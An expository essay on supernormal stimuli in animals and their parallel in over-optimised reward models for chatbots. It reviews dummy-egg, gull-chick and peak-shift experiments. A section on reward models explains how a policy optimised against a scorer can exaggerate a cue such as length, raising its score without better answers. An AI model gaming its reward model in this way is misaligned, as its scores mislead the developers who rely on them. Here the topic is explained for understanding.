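# Supernormal stimuli in animals and over-optimised reward models

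## What it means to exploit a detector by exaggeration

A supernormal stimulus is an object, usually an artificial one, that draws a stronger response from an animal than the natural object the response evolved for. Mayflies near mountain streams, for example, lay eggs in large numbers on dry asphalt roads, where the eggs die. Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998), in *Why Do Mayflies Lay Their Eggs En Masse on Dry Asphalt Roads*, explained that mayflies find water by the horizontally polarised light its surface reflects. Darker, smoother asphalt polarises light more strongly and attracts more mayflies.

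A detector, in the broad sense, is any evolved or trained mechanism that turns an input into a response strength or a score. Mayflies have one for water. Engineers build others, such as image classifiers that score photographs and reward models that score chatbots' answers, and these networks give some inputs very high scores they don't deserve. Which properties of a detector let an exaggerated input exploit it, and do trained networks share those properties with animals' detectors?

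Seven possible explanations for why exaggeration can exploit a detector recur in the research. The detector may rely on few cues. It may add its cues up, so that a lot of one makes up for a lack of another. Its response may keep rising past the range of familiar inputs. The process that shaped it may have included good examples but no bad ones beyond their range, or may have made a missed opportunity worse than a false alarm. There may be nothing to correct the detector after it responds. The detector may also be subject to an optimiser, a process that searches for whatever raises its output.

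### Cues and releasing mechanisms

The classical ideas of ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour, come from Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen in the 1930s. *Innate releasing mechanisms and fixed action patterns* (Ronacher, 2019) recounts that Lorenz pictured a "neural filter" that selects a few relevant stimuli from the mass of sensory messages. Tinbergen renamed this filter the innate releasing mechanism and called the features that get through it sign stimuli. The shorter word "cue" covers any feature of an input that a detector responds to, whether the red of a fish's belly or the length of a written answer.

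A response can depend on very few cues. Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, reviewed experiments in which robins holding a territory attacked a bare tuft of red feathers but ignored a complete stuffed young robin, which has a brown breast. Animals can see more cues than they respond to. Male grayling butterflies chase paper models of any colour when pursuing females, and Tinbergen long thought the species was colour-blind, but the same males strongly prefer yellow and blue when looking for flowers. A releasing mechanism is therefore specific to one response, and an animal can ignore a cue in one activity that it uses in another.

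Animals respond to cues because no sense organ can register the outcome that matters. For an egg-laying mayfly, that outcome is whether her eggs will hatch, which lies in the future, while her eyes detect only light. As long as nearly every surface that polarised light strongly and horizontally was water, females that followed such light left offspring.

The philosopher Nathan Cofnas (2016), in *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, discusses an especially clear case of the gap between cue and target. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them along the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, the pull leads them down to the oxygen-poor water they need. If a northern bacterium is moved to the southern hemisphere, the same pull leads it up into oxygen-rich water. The magnets still work, but their pull no longer leads to oxygen-poor water.

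Vertebrate researchers lost enthusiasm for releasing mechanisms after the early 1960s. Ronacher suggests this was probably because innate and learned parts of behaviour proved hard to tell apart. The idea fared better in research on crickets and grasshoppers, because in temperate regions their young never overlap with the parent generation and so cannot learn the song from it. The word "detector" applies whether the selectivity comes from genes, experience or an engineer.

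### A test with three parts

An input exploits a detector by exaggeration when all of these hold:

1. The input lies outside the range of inputs that shaped the detector.
2. The response to it exceeds the response to the best natural input.
3. There is no more of what the detector stands for in this input than in the natural one.

Crude oil comes close to meeting all the conditions. Horváth, Bernáth and Molnár (1998), in *Dragonflies Find Crude Oil Visually More Attractive than Water*, set out trays of oil and trays of water and compared the dragonflies that each trapped. Oil polarises reflected light more strongly than water does, some species prefer it, and it kills them. Only the second condition is in doubt, because the oil was compared with trays of water, which are not the best ponds a dragonfly could find.

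Other artificial surfaces also tend to polarise light more strongly than natural water does. *Color polarization vision mediates the strength of an evolutionary trap* (Robertson and Horváth, 2018) gives the degree of polarisation, the share of light that vibrates in a single plane, as about 30 to 80 per cent for natural water and 80 to 100 per cent for asphalt, glass buildings, black cars and solar panels. An evolutionary trap is a situation in which rapid change leaves animals preferring a poor resource to a good one. Cues other than polarisation can also create such traps. In the paper's night-time experiment, with lamps hung over trays of salad oil, most families of aquatic insect responded to the unpolarised light.

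The requirement about range keeps the definition from covering ordinary preferences for better options. *Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions* describes an experiment in which researchers offered printed replicas of snail shells to cichlid fish that shelter in empty shells. The most common pattern was an open-ended preference, in which the fish favoured the most exaggerated shell on offer. But the most exaggerated replicas were three standard deviations above the population mean, which is extreme but still plausible in nature, so a fish that picked one may simply have been picking the best shell. The researchers note that a formal test for supernormal stimuli would need replicas beyond that point.

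KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) retells how the entomologists Gwynne and Rentz placed four beer bottles on open ground. Within half an hour, two of the bottles had attracted beetles. Six males mounted the bottles in all, and none left until somebody moved it. The counts include no female beetles for comparison, so they show that a bottle can attract males, but not that it attracts them more strongly than a female does. Tinbergen had warned about this problem decades earlier. A highly motivated animal responds to good and bad dummies alike, so a response to a dummy means little until someone compares it with the response to the live animal.

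The mayfly evidence has the same problem. Kriska and colleagues laid test surfaces on a road beside a creek near Budapest. One evening in May 1996, 166 mayflies of one species landed within 30 seconds on a ten-centimetre square of shiny black plastic, while none landed on the same area of white plastic or aluminium foil. Darkness alone did not explain the difference, because in five counts the following year, shiny black plastic drew 241 landings from another species and matt black cloth drew one. These choice experiments are good evidence about the cue, but none of the test surfaces was water, so they do not show whether a road attracts more mayflies than a creek. Robertson and Horváth state that water-seeking insects prefer the artificial surfaces to water, but for mayflies that claim has to rest on other work.

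The last condition, about what the detector stands for, is needed because a stronger response is sometimes correct. Male sticklebacks court fish with swollen bellies, and the swelling stands for eggs. If a female carried more eggs than any female before her, she would lie outside the familiar range and draw the most courtship, but courting her would be an excellent decision and no exploitation would have occurred. The condition is "no more" rather than "none" because an exaggerated food can still feed the person who eats it.

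### Exaggeration and mimicry

A mimic only has to match the cue that a detector responds to. Tinbergen describes male sticklebacks whose bellies swelled from overfeeding until other males courted them as females. These fish had the right cue but no eggs, and their bellies did not need to be larger than a real female's.

Parasitic hairworms (nematomorphs) grow inside mantids and make them move towards horizontally polarised light, which normally leads them to the water the worm needs. *A potential evolutionary trap for the extended phenotype of a nematomorph parasite* reports that asphalt roads polarised light to nearly the same degree as permanent bodies of water, and that infected mantids walked on asphalt more often than on cement. This similarity can explain the behaviour without any exaggeration. Whether a given road mimics water or exaggerates it depends on how strongly the road and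 the water each polarise light.

Mimicry works if the detector gives the same response to two things that differ in value, whereas exaggeration works only if the response is still rising at the edge of the natural range. If the response levels off there, the exaggerated object draws no stronger a response than a good copy, and if it falls, the exaggerated object draws a weaker one. A ceiling on the response would therefore remove the exaggerated object's advantage over the real thing but would not affect the copy.

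### Classifiers, reward models and policies

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of categories, such as cat, dog or lorry. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers called parameters. The network computes a score for each category and outputs the one with the highest score.

To train a neural network to classify images, engineers collect correctly labelled photographs. An algorithm compares the network's scores with the labels, calculates which way to adjust each parameter so that the correct label scores higher relative to the others, and makes a small adjustment. Repeating this many times is called gradient training. It produces a detector, in the sense above, for each category, which takes in pixels and outputs a score. Nobody chooses the cues, so the network ends up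 with whatever features of the training photographs helped to separate the labels.

For an essay or a piece of advice there is no correct label, so developers collect comparisons. A person, or another model, looks at two answers to the same request and chooses the better one. A reward model is a network that takes an answer, along with the request, and outputs a single number, r. Training fits that number to the choices through the following formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model:

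P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of r(A) − r(B). If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the difference is 1. Since e^(−1) is about 0.37, the predicted chance that a judge prefers A is 1/1.37, or about 73 per cent. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a difference of 3 gives 95 per cent. Training widens the gap a little if the judge chose A, but if the judge chose B, it pushes to narrow the gap about 2.7 times as hard, because the prediction was further off.

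The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73 per cent, so a score of 102 means nothing by itself. The difference has no upper limit. The predicted probability approaches 100 per cent without reaching it, so if judges always choose the answer with more of some feature, a larger difference always fits their choices slightly better.

Developers use a reward model because its scores cost less than human judgments. The model whose answers it scores is called the policy. Developers can have the policy write, for example, sixteen answers and keep the one that scores highest, or they can train the policy by adjusting its parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Both methods search for inputs that raise the output of a detector, in this case the reward model. If the search goes too far, the score can rise while the answers get worse,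 which is called over-optimisation.

The three conditions apply to reward models with little change. The range that shaped the detector is the set of answers in the training comparisons, the best natural input is the best of those answers, and the score stands for a careful judge's preference. For example, a reward model that uses length as a cue might be given an answer ten times as long as any that the judges compared. If that answer outscores the best one in the comparisons, but careful judges find it no better, it has exploited the reward model by exaggeration.

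### How evolution, learning and training differ

Mayflies with worse detectors leave fewer descendants, and this is the only feedback evolution provides; it does not correct individual responses. The feedback is slow, but it weights each mistake by the offspring lost, and Cofnas notes that organisms may therefore lean towards false alarms or towards misses. Robertson and Horváth point out that insects that lay on an artificial surface then die, typically without a second opportunity to reproduce.

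In *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies*, Sandoval-Granillo, Ensaldo-Cárdenas and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that later generations had changed. They set out strongly and weakly polarising trays, with and without water, at four places in western Mexico, from a reserve with no cars to a town with 257. Some species preferred the polarising trays and others responded to water or colour, but most of the species present were not attracted to the traps. Behaviour differed little between the more and less exposed places, which could mean that selection is weak or that the insects already used other cues. Four places is a small sample. Of the insects recorded, 130 were male and 6 female, so the study provides little evidence about where females lay.

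An animal's detector can come to use more cues as the animal learns. Tinbergen cites experiments on a cichlid fish in which a male reared alone courted very simple models, including a silvery ball, whereas males reared among their own kind courted only live females. Experience had made the detector for mates much more selective, but the detector for rivals stayed as crude as before. Learning can also produce lasting errors. In imprinting, an animal forms its picture of a mate or a parent during a short early period and cannot revise it afterwards. Cofnas gives the example of a mallard drake raised by greylag geese alongside other mallards, which flocks with mallards but courts geese.

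Gradient training is far more direct than either, since every example yields a correction to every parameter. With the plain formula above, though, the size of the correction depends on how wrong the prediction was, not on how much harm the mistake would do in use. Unlike the mayfly's ancestors, a reward model also gets a losing example in every comparison. But the losers generally come from the same models as the winners, so the reward model may learn little from them about answers more extreme than both. Unless developers collect new comparisons, correction stops when the reward model's training ends, which is when the policy starts being optimised to raise its score. By contrast, road builders did not choose asphalt for its effect on mayflies, and attracting them does not make it shinier.

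## The dummy experiments, 1937 to 1982, and their re-examination

Much of the classical evidence for supernormal stimuli comes from experiments on nesting birds. Ground-nesting birds will try to sit on many rounded objects, and several species roll a displaced egg back into the nest. An experimenter can therefore offer dummy eggs of any size or colour and see which ones a bird prefers.

Koehler and Zagarus described an early case in a 1937 paper on the breeding behaviour of the ringed plover. A plover's own eggs are light brown with darker brown spots, but the birds preferred dummies with black spots on a white ground, which have much more contrast. In his 1951 book *The Study of Instinct*, Tinbergen described an oystercatcher given a choice between an egg of its own size, one the size of a herring gull's, and a dummy twice as long as the gull's egg. It usually chose the largest, which was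 far too big for it to brood. Herring gulls also preferred oversized eggs.

Magnus found a similar preference in 1958 in the silver-washed fritillary, a butterfly whose males chase the flashing orange wings of females. He replaced the female with a rotating striped drum, which he could make flicker much faster than beating wings. The males' interest kept rising past the natural flicker rate, up to about the rate at which a butterfly's eye can no longer separate one flash from the next.

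### How cues add up

The eggs and the drum exaggerated one cue at a time, but most animals respond to several at once. Male grayling butterflies chase paper females of any colour, and Tinbergen and three co-workers tested which other cues start the chase. Males chased dark models more than white ones, fluttering models more than gliding ones, and near models more than distant ones. A white, gliding model drew few chases, and painting it dark increased them as much as making it flutter did.

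Seitz had already found this pattern in a cichlid fish in 1940. The strength of a male's response depended on how many of the relevant cues a dummy had, whichever ones they were. Tinbergen called this heterogeneous summation, and a plainer name is additive summation. He compared it to a reservoir into which every cue pours its share, with only the level in the reservoir affecting the response. As a formula:

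response = baseline + gain from cue 1 + gain from cue 2 + ...

If the formula is right, each cue adds the same amount whatever other cues are present. The grayling results don't prove this, because painting the model or making it flutter would also have increased the response if the cues multiplied. The difference matters for exploitation. An object that completely lacks one cue gets no response if cues multiply, but if they add, a large amount of another cue can make up for the missing one. The object can then draw a strong response while looking very little like the real thing.

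Because the effects of cues add together, it is also easy to miss one. Leiner found that female sticklebacks still followed males under light of a single colour, which hid the male's red belly, and he concluded that the red had no function. Tinbergen disagreed. He had watched a one-legged herring gull live successfully in the wild for several years, which did not show that a gull's second leg has no function. Suppose, for illustration, that the red belly contributes 3 units, the male's zigzag dance 4 and the female's own readiness to spawn 3, and that she follows whenever the total reaches 6. Without the red the total is 7, so she still follows. If her readiness drops to 1, the total is 8 with the red and 5 without it, so she follows only when she can see the red. Tinbergen therefore advised testing animals of moderate motivation and always comparing their responses with and without the cue.

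Some cues are relations between parts, and enlarging one part alone doesn't strengthen them. Nestling thrushes gape at the parent's head. When Tinbergen and Kuenen attached two "heads" to a cardboard body four centimetres across, the nestlings gaped at the one-centimetre head rather than the three-centimetre one. On an eight-centimetre body, they gaped at the larger head. The cue was the size of the head relative to the body, so the nestlings would eventually stop responding if an experimenter kept enlarging the head.

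Baerends and Drent published the most careful work on additive summation in 1982, in a monograph of more than 400 pages on the herring gull and its egg. They placed two dummy eggs on the rim of a nest and recorded which one the gull rolled in first. Many gulls favoured one side of the nest regardless of the eggs, which would spoil a simple choice test. They used this bias to measure preference by putting the larger egg on the side the gull disliked and finding how much larger it had to be before the gull chose it.

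The same method can measure one cue in units of another, so researchers call it titration, after the technique in chemistry. Suppose a gull is equally likely to pick a plain green egg and a plain brown egg that is 10 per cent larger. Green is then worth a 10 per cent increase in size. The experimenter can repeat the comparison with speckled eggs, and if green is still worth 10 per cent, its value doesn't depend on the speckles. Gulls preferred larger eggs, green to brown, and speckled to plain, and the value of each feature stayed roughly the same when the others changed. These results are much better evidence for addition than the grayling's chases, because titration tests whether each feature's gain stays constant.

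Tinbergen and Booy reported in 1937 that blue, yellow, black and white eggs were equally good at getting a herring gull to sit, but red eggs were different. A gull offered a red egg of normal shape would begin to sit down, peck at the egg, and begin to sit again. The shape released sitting and the colour released pecking, which competed with sitting instead of lowering a single total for the egg.

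### The red patch and the lost correction

The most famous dummy experiments used herring gull chicks. A chick begs by pecking at its parent's bill, which is yellow with a red patch on the lower half, and the parent regurgitates food. In 1937 Goethe showed chicks two stuffed gull heads, one with its natural bill and one with the red patch painted yellow. Two chicks taken from a nest pecked 66 times at the natural head and 26 times at the painted one. The experiment used only four chicks, but Tinbergen thought Goethe had proved the importance of the patch "beyond doubt". He suggested trying patches of other colours and in other positions.

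Tinbergen's own experiment used cardboard heads and became a textbook demonstration that chicks prefer red, but the original data did not show this. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of the Leiden biologist Carel ten Cate, recalls that Tinbergen left his data sheets and models in Leiden when he moved to Oxford, and that they ended up with ten Cate. Ten Cate compared the sheets with what Tinbergen had published and found discrepancies.

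*Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) reports that in the original data, chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. Tinbergen later attributed this to a mistake in the design. The chicks had seen the red-patched model more often than any other and might have grown tired of it, so he adjusted the figures. His later accounts left out the adjustment and described an experiment he had never carried out, in which chicks saw every model equally often. *Taking science on faith* (2009) quotes a news report in *Nature* that compared the study to "an anecdote that became slightly more legendary" with each retelling.

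The Leiden group then ran both versions of the experiment with replicas of the old models. As in Tinbergen's data, the model with the red patch was not the favourite when chicks saw it more often than the others, but it came first when they saw all the models equally often. The ranking of the other models did not change. The group also confirmed that the extra exposure had caused a disproportionate loss of interest in the red model, so Tinbergen's guess about his error was right.

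Acronym Required's *Gulled?* raises the question of whether the affair is more than a footnote, given that the result held up. It is a footnote to the finding about the patch's colour, but it matters more for interpreting other dummy experiments, because it shows that the number of times an animal meets a dummy can change which dummy seems best. Readers of Tinbergen's later accounts could not have known that this had happened.

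The patch experiment also did not test exaggeration, since red is the patch's natural colour. The claim that gull chicks respond to a supernormal stimulus is based on a different object.

### The striped red rod

Tinbergen and Perdeck published that claim in 1950. They showed newly hatched herring gull chicks a long series of model heads, each slightly altered, and counted the pecks. A long, narrow bill drew more pecks than a normal one. A thin red rod with three white rings near its pointed tip, shown without a head, drew the most pecks. Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test these differences statistically.

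Other species gave less clear results. *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head* describes tests from June 1959, in which Hailman showed painted cardboard heads to laughing gull chicks on an island in North Carolina. Nine chicks saw the models with different bills. They pecked 26.8 times a minute at the normal model and 20.7 times at the one with a long, thin bill. The difference was not statistically significant, and three of the nine pecked more at the long bill, but the results show no sign of a supernormal response. Hailman's chicks ranged from newly hatched to old enough to be growing flight feathers, so some had already spent time with real parents.

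Hailman's results also fit badly with simple addition. A head without a bill drew 1.1 pecks a minute and a bill without a head drew 7.1, a total of 8.2. The complete model drew 19.2, more than twice that total. However, later experiments by other researchers did find additive responses in laughing gulls.

The most thorough modern study of the rod is Ross-Smith's 2009 doctoral thesis, *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*. Ross-Smith studied this close relative of the herring gull on Flat Holm, an island in the Bristol Channel. The chicks in the main experiments came from an incubator and had never seen a parent. Each chick saw each object for 30 seconds. The control was a flat card model of an adult's head with a yellow bill and a red spot.

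In the addition experiment, 22 chicks saw the control, the striped rod and four heads that each had one feature of the rod. The control drew 10.41 pecks. A bill of double length drew 11.05 and a thin bill drew 10.50, so neither change of shape made a noticeable difference. A red bill drew 13.94. Three white stripes drew 17.09, and this was the only one of the four increases that was statistically significant. The striped rod drew 20.91.

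These figures make Hailman's result less puzzling. If length and thinness have almost no effect and the stripes account for most of the response, there is little reason to expect chicks to respond more to a long, thin bill without stripes than to a normal one. The herring gull chicks of 1950 did respond more to such a bill, perhaps because the species or the methods differed.

The four gains in the addition experiment are 0.64, 0.09, 3.53 and 6.68. Adding them to the control's 10.41 gives about 21.4, very close to the 20.91 pecks that the rod received. Ross-Smith takes this as additive summation. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prediction combines the errors of five averages. Based on the standard errors in the thesis, the gap between prediction and result is uncertain by nearly four pecks either way, so the data are also compatible with a true gap of seven pecks.

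The rod also lacks the control's head, with its eye, face and yellow bill, so it differs from the control in more than the four added features. Adding up those features' effects is valid only if the missing parts contribute nothing. Tinbergen and Perdeck found that the head made no difference to herring gull chicks, but it clearly did for Hailman's laughing gulls. A fairer test would have included a head with a long, thin, red and striped bill.

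The removal experiment approached the question from the other end. Another 22 chicks saw the control, the rod and four heads that each had three of the rod's four features. The gains from the addition experiment predict how many pecks each object should have drawn:

| Object | Pecks predicted by adding gains | Pecks observed |
|---|---|---|
| Control head | 10.4 | 20.1 |
| Long, thin, red, no stripes | 14.7 | 14.1 |
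| Long, thin, striped, not red | 17.8 | 17.6 |
| Thin, red, striped, normal length | 20.7 | 18.9 |
| Long, red, striped, normal thickness | 21.3 | 22.3 |
| Striped rod | 21.4 | 22.0 |

Adding up the effects of the features predicts the response well for every object except the control, where the prediction is far off. The control was the same kind of card head as before, but it drew almost twice as many pecks, significantly more than the head with a long, thin, red bill and no stripes. That head had three extra features and drew six fewer pecks, which could not happen if features only ever added to the response. The rod had previously drawn twice as many pecks as the control, but the difference was now too small to be statistically significant.

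Ross-Smith suggests that seeing so many attractive objects raised the chicks' general readiness to peck. Tinbergen had warned in 1948 about this kind of after-effect, in which a weak dummy draws more responses because a strong one was shown shortly before. But a general rise should also have increased pecking at the head without stripes, which drew slightly fewer pecks than predicted. The chicks may instead have tired of the features most of the objects shared, as the Leiden chicks tired of the red patch, which would have made the control a novelty. Ross-Smith considers this unlikely, since the models in the addition experiment had even more in common and pecking did not decline there.

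Where the pecks landed may be part of the answer. In the removal experiment, about six of the 20 pecks at the control hit the eye, compared with fewer than one in the addition experiment. Without the pecks at the eye, the control would lead the head without stripes by fewer than two pecks. The rod's missing head is therefore a more serious problem, because the pecks at a head model include pecks at an eye, which the rod lacks.

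The rule of addition also does not specify how the response changes as a single cue grows. Ross-Smith gave 54 chicks rods of seven thicknesses. The thinnest, at 1 millimetre, drew 13.30 pecks. The count peaked at about 18.6 for rods of 3 and 4.5 millimetres and fell to 15.66 at 12 millimetres. The control's bill was 16.5 millimetres deep, so the best rods were much thinner than a natural bill. Chicks also preferred stripes 2 or 3 millimetres wide, and covering the whole length of the object with stripes was generally no better than having three. The chicks' preference therefore peaked beyond the natural bill, whereas the fritillary's preference for flicker kept rising up to the fastest rate its eye could follow.

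Chicks strongly preferred stripes when they could choose between striped and plain objects. Ten chicks faced a card with two red arms, one plain and one with three stripes. When the stripes were 3 millimetres wide, the chicks pecked the striped arm 16.30 times on average and the plain arm 1.40 times, a ratio of nearly twelve to one. When chicks saw objects one at a time, they pecked the rod only about one and a half times as often as the long, thin, red bill without stripes. The objects in the two tests differed somewhat, but the comparison suggests that a moderate difference in response can become much larger when chicks see the alternatives side by side.

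### Why chicks prefer the rod

Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the rod resembled a parent's bill as a newly hatched chick first sees it. From below, the bill looks narrow and the red spot looks like a long, thin mark. They attributed the effect of the white rings to extra contrast. Hailman thought something similar might explain the laughing gulls' interest in long and pointed bills.

Ross-Smith tested the idea with 31 inexperienced chicks and a card model of the head seen from underneath. The model drew 16.23 pecks, no more than the 17.13 for the head in profile, while the rod drew 21.74. Chicks aimed better at the view from below, missing the red spot with 10.9 per cent of pecks, compared with 19.4 per cent for the profile. They may therefore be suited to feeding from that angle, but this doesn't explain why they peck more at the rod. The response to the rod also grew stronger over the first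 two days, although Tinbergen and Perdeck had argued that the preference served only the first feed. Chicks of several gull species whose parents have no red spot also show supernormal pecking.

Another possibility is that the rod looks like food. Many gulls switch to worms, small fish and other soft prey when their chicks are very young, and a reddish, segmented worm looks much like a thin red rod with stripes. When chicks chose between striped and plain food, they aimed 119 of 180 first pecks at the striped item. When they chose between live worms, strips and discs of food, they pecked most at the discs, which were the size of the parent's red spot, but ate 70.6 per cent of the worms they pecked and only 38.6 per cent of the discs. Some of this evidence is less well controlled than the rod experiments, because Ross-Smith could not be certain that a parent had never fed the chicks in these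 choice tests.

Two findings also hint that chicks treat the rod differently from a parent. Conover and Miller found in 1981 that gull chicks called at model heads but stayed fairly quiet in front of rods, even while pecking at them vigorously. In Ross-Smith's experiments, older chicks from wild nests pecked less at flat card heads and more at realistic ones, presumably because they had learned what their parents looked like, but they did not peck less at the rod.

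Some results are weak evidence against the food explanation. Chicks pecked often at a small shape attached to the tip of a model's bill, but the shape did not raise the total number of pecks, whereas the rod drew far more. The evidence is weak because the shapes did not look much like real food. If the food explanation is right, the rod should be compared with a worm rather than a bill, and it is supernormal only if chicks peck at it more than at a worm. Ross-Smith's experiments did not include that comparison.

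The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran suggested in 2004 that the preference is an accident of how the chick's nervous system is wired and has no use. Simple network models show how such by-products can arise. The strong effect of white stripes fits Ramachandran's idea, because none of the large white-headed gulls has white stripes on its bill. But Ross-Smith did not design the experiments to test it, and a preference that evolved for worms would also produce a response to stripes that no parent has.

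Ross-Smith offers several reasons why parents have not evolved striped bills, which would presumably make their chicks beg harder. Constant pecking uses a chick's energy, and a very attractive bill might distract it from the food. The red spot also varies with an adult's condition, so a mate can use it to judge the adult's health, which might not be possible with white stripes. These disadvantages are plausible, but nobody has measured them against the benefit of harder begging.

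Ross-Smith proposes testing chicks of many gull species to find out whether the preference for the rod is an adaptation or an accident of how the nervous system is wired. If all the species preferred the same rod, that would favour an accident, while differences between species would favour adaptation. But a shared preference would be hard to interpret, because many gull species feed worms and small fish to their young, so an adaptive preference for striped food could be just as widespread as an accidental one.

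## Peak shift and the missing negative examples, 1937 to 1983

Nobody knows exactly which bills and worms shaped a gull chick's preferences. When an animal learns a preference in the laboratory, the experimenter chooses every example, good and bad, and can then test the animal on stimuli outside that set. Psychologists who did this found that animals can come to prefer a stimulus they have never encountered to the one that earned them food.

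In the basic training, an animal is rewarded for responding to one stimulus, S+, but not for responding to another, S−. The experimenter then presents a range of similar stimuli and plots how strongly the animal responds to each, which gives a generalisation gradient. After training on S+ alone, the gradient usually peaks at S+ and falls away on both sides. In *Spatial peak shift and generalization in pigeons*, Cheng, Spetch and Johnston found that this gradient was roughly Gaussian (bell-shaped) when S+ was a square at a fixed place on a screen.

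### Spence's subtraction

The American psychologist Kenneth Spence worked out in 1937 what adding an S− should do to this curve. He wanted to explain why a chimpanzee that has learned to choose the larger of two squares often prefers a still larger one. Wolfgang Köhler had taken such choices as evidence that animals learn the relation "larger", but Spence argued that animals could make them without learning the relation. In his account, reward builds up a tendency to respond (excitation), which is strongest at S+ and spreads to similar stimuli. Non-reward builds up a tendency not to respond (inhibition), which spreads around S− in the same way. The strength of the animal's response to any stimulus is the excitation minus the inhibition.

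Suppose both curves are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, S+ is at 0, S− is at −1, and the inhibition is half as strong as the excitation. Then:

response(x) = e^(−x²/2) − 0.5 × e^(−(x+1)²/2)

| Position of stimulus | Excitation | Inhibition | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (S−) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 0 (S+) | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
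| 2 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The strongest response goes to a stimulus at about 0.29, on the far side of S+ from S−. Excitation peaks at S+, so its curve is nearly flat there, while inhibition is falling steeply. Moving from 0 to 0.29 therefore lowers excitation by only about 0.04 but lowers inhibition by about 0.09. This displacement is called peak shift.

The size of the shift depends on the distance between S− and S+ and on the strength of the inhibition. If S− moves out to −2, the peak falls back to 0.11, and with S− at −3 it is barely past S+. With S− at −1, making the inhibition 0.8 times as strong as the excitation, instead of half, moves the peak out to 0.45. Adding an equally strong second S− at +1 brings the peak back to exactly 0, so the shift requires negative examples on only one side.

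The model also limits how much exaggeration can strengthen the response. At 0.29 the response is only about 6 per cent stronger than at S+, and at 3 it has almost disappeared. *Peak Shift Discrimination Learning as a Mechanism of Signal Evolution* (Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj, 2005) accordingly describes peak shift as a directional but limited preference for unusual stimuli.

### Hanson's pigeons

In experiments published in 1957 and 1959, Hanson trained pigeons to peck a key for food when it was lit with green light of 550 nanometres. A control group had only this training. The other groups each also saw a light of longer wavelength, at 555, 560, 570 or 590 nanometres, and got no food for pecking at it.

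The control birds pecked most at 550 nanometres, the light they had trained with. Birds with an S− of 570 pecked most at about 540, a light they had never been rewarded for pecking. Livesey and McLaren (2009) recount in *Discrimination and Generalization Along a Simple Dimension* that birds with an S− of 560 also strongly preferred 540 to 550, but responded much less at 530 and below. Across the groups, the gradient moved further the closer S− was to S+, as the subtraction predicts.

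Spence's model predicts a lower peak for the birds trained with an S− than for the control group, because subtracting inhibition can only lower a curve, but their peak was higher. The psychologist John Staddon offers an explanation in the textbook chapter *Stimulus Control and Performance*. A hungry pigeon divides its time between pecking and other activities, such as pacing and turning away. If one light never brings food, the bird can do most of its pacing during that light, which leaves more time for pecking during the other. In Staddon's equations, the response is still a weighted difference of two Gaussian curves, but competition for time also divides the whole difference by a number smaller than one, which makes the curve taller without moving its peak sideways.

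A negative example seems to shift the peak only when it resembles S+ and the animal has to hold back a response to it. If S+ stays on for an hour a day for several days and S− follows for as long, Staddon expects no peak shift, even though the animal learns to respond only to S+. Terrace introduced S− so briefly and gradually that pigeons almost never pecked it. They learned to tell the stimuli apart but showed no inhibitory gradient around S−, which left nothing to subtract from the gradient around S+.

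### Bees and people

Bumblebees show a weaker version of the effect. Strang and Muth (2023), in *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, used paper flowers in six colours from green to blue, labelled A to F. C flowers held sugar water and F flowers held plain water. Once a bee chose correctly eight times out of ten, the researchers gave it flowers of all six colours, none with sugar, and counted its first 20 visits.

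The bees visited B, which they had never seen in training, about as often as C. Strang and Muth call this a relatively weak peak shift. With only six colours, it is hard to say whether the peak had moved somewhere between B and C or had only broadened. Lindsay, Andersson and colleagues (2019), in *Endless forms of sexual selection*, use a separate term, area shift, for a gradient with more responses on the side away from S− but no change in the position of its peak. The bees may have shown only that. Spence's model would predict a small effect, because S− was three colours away from S+.

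People often behave differently. In most experiments with simple stimuli, such as brightness or the tilt of a line, their accuracy keeps rising towards the ends of the range instead of peaking near the training stimuli. This is probably because they work out a relational rule, such as "the brighter one goes on the left". The rule is easiest to apply to the most extreme stimuli, even though these look least like the training stimuli.

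Livesey and McLaren tried to make such a rule hard to find. They asked people to sort two very similar shades of green into two categories, and showed an unrelated pattern between greens to prevent direct comparison. They then tested people without feedback on a wider range of hues. In the first experiment, with 32 people, accuracy in the first third of the test peaked three steps beyond the training shades and fell for hues further out. By the last third, it no longer fell towards the ends of the range.

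In their second experiment, Livesey and McLaren added a questionnaire asking how the training colours had differed. They excluded 28 people who had barely learned the task, leaving 74. From the start of the test, the 42 who could describe the difference were more accurate the more extreme the colour was. The 32 who could not showed a peak shift at first, but it faded as the wider range of colours made the difference obvious.

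The questionnaire came after the test, so some people who seemed to have known the rule all along may have discovered it late. That would tend to weaken the contrast between the groups, not create it. More seriously, people who could describe the difference had also done better in training, so the groups differed in more than whether they had a rule.

Lee and Livesey (2018), in *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules*, largely avoid this problem by controlling how useful the rule was. People sorted patterns of nine circles that differed in both colour and size, and were told to attend to one of the two features. For one group, a rule about that feature worked throughout the test. For the second group, it helped on only half the trials, because on the rest the categories differed only in the other feature. Accuracy rose steadily towards the extremes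 in the first group, while the second showed a peak shift. People in the second group switched between these two patterns of response depending on whether the rule had worked on the previous trial. They had apparently learned both the rule and what the stimuli looked like, and relied on similarity when the rule failed.

*Peak shift and rules in human generalization* (2018) tested a rival explanation for peak shift in people, that it could come from averaging people who follow different rules. If some respond most to the trained colour and others respond more the bluer a colour is, the average can peak just past the trained colour although no individual's responses do. The rules people reported closely matched the shapes of their gradients. Averaging would not easily explain the trial-to-trial switching that Lee and Livesey found, but the possibility of averaging makes a shifted peak in a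 group's average weak evidence for Spence's mechanism in people.

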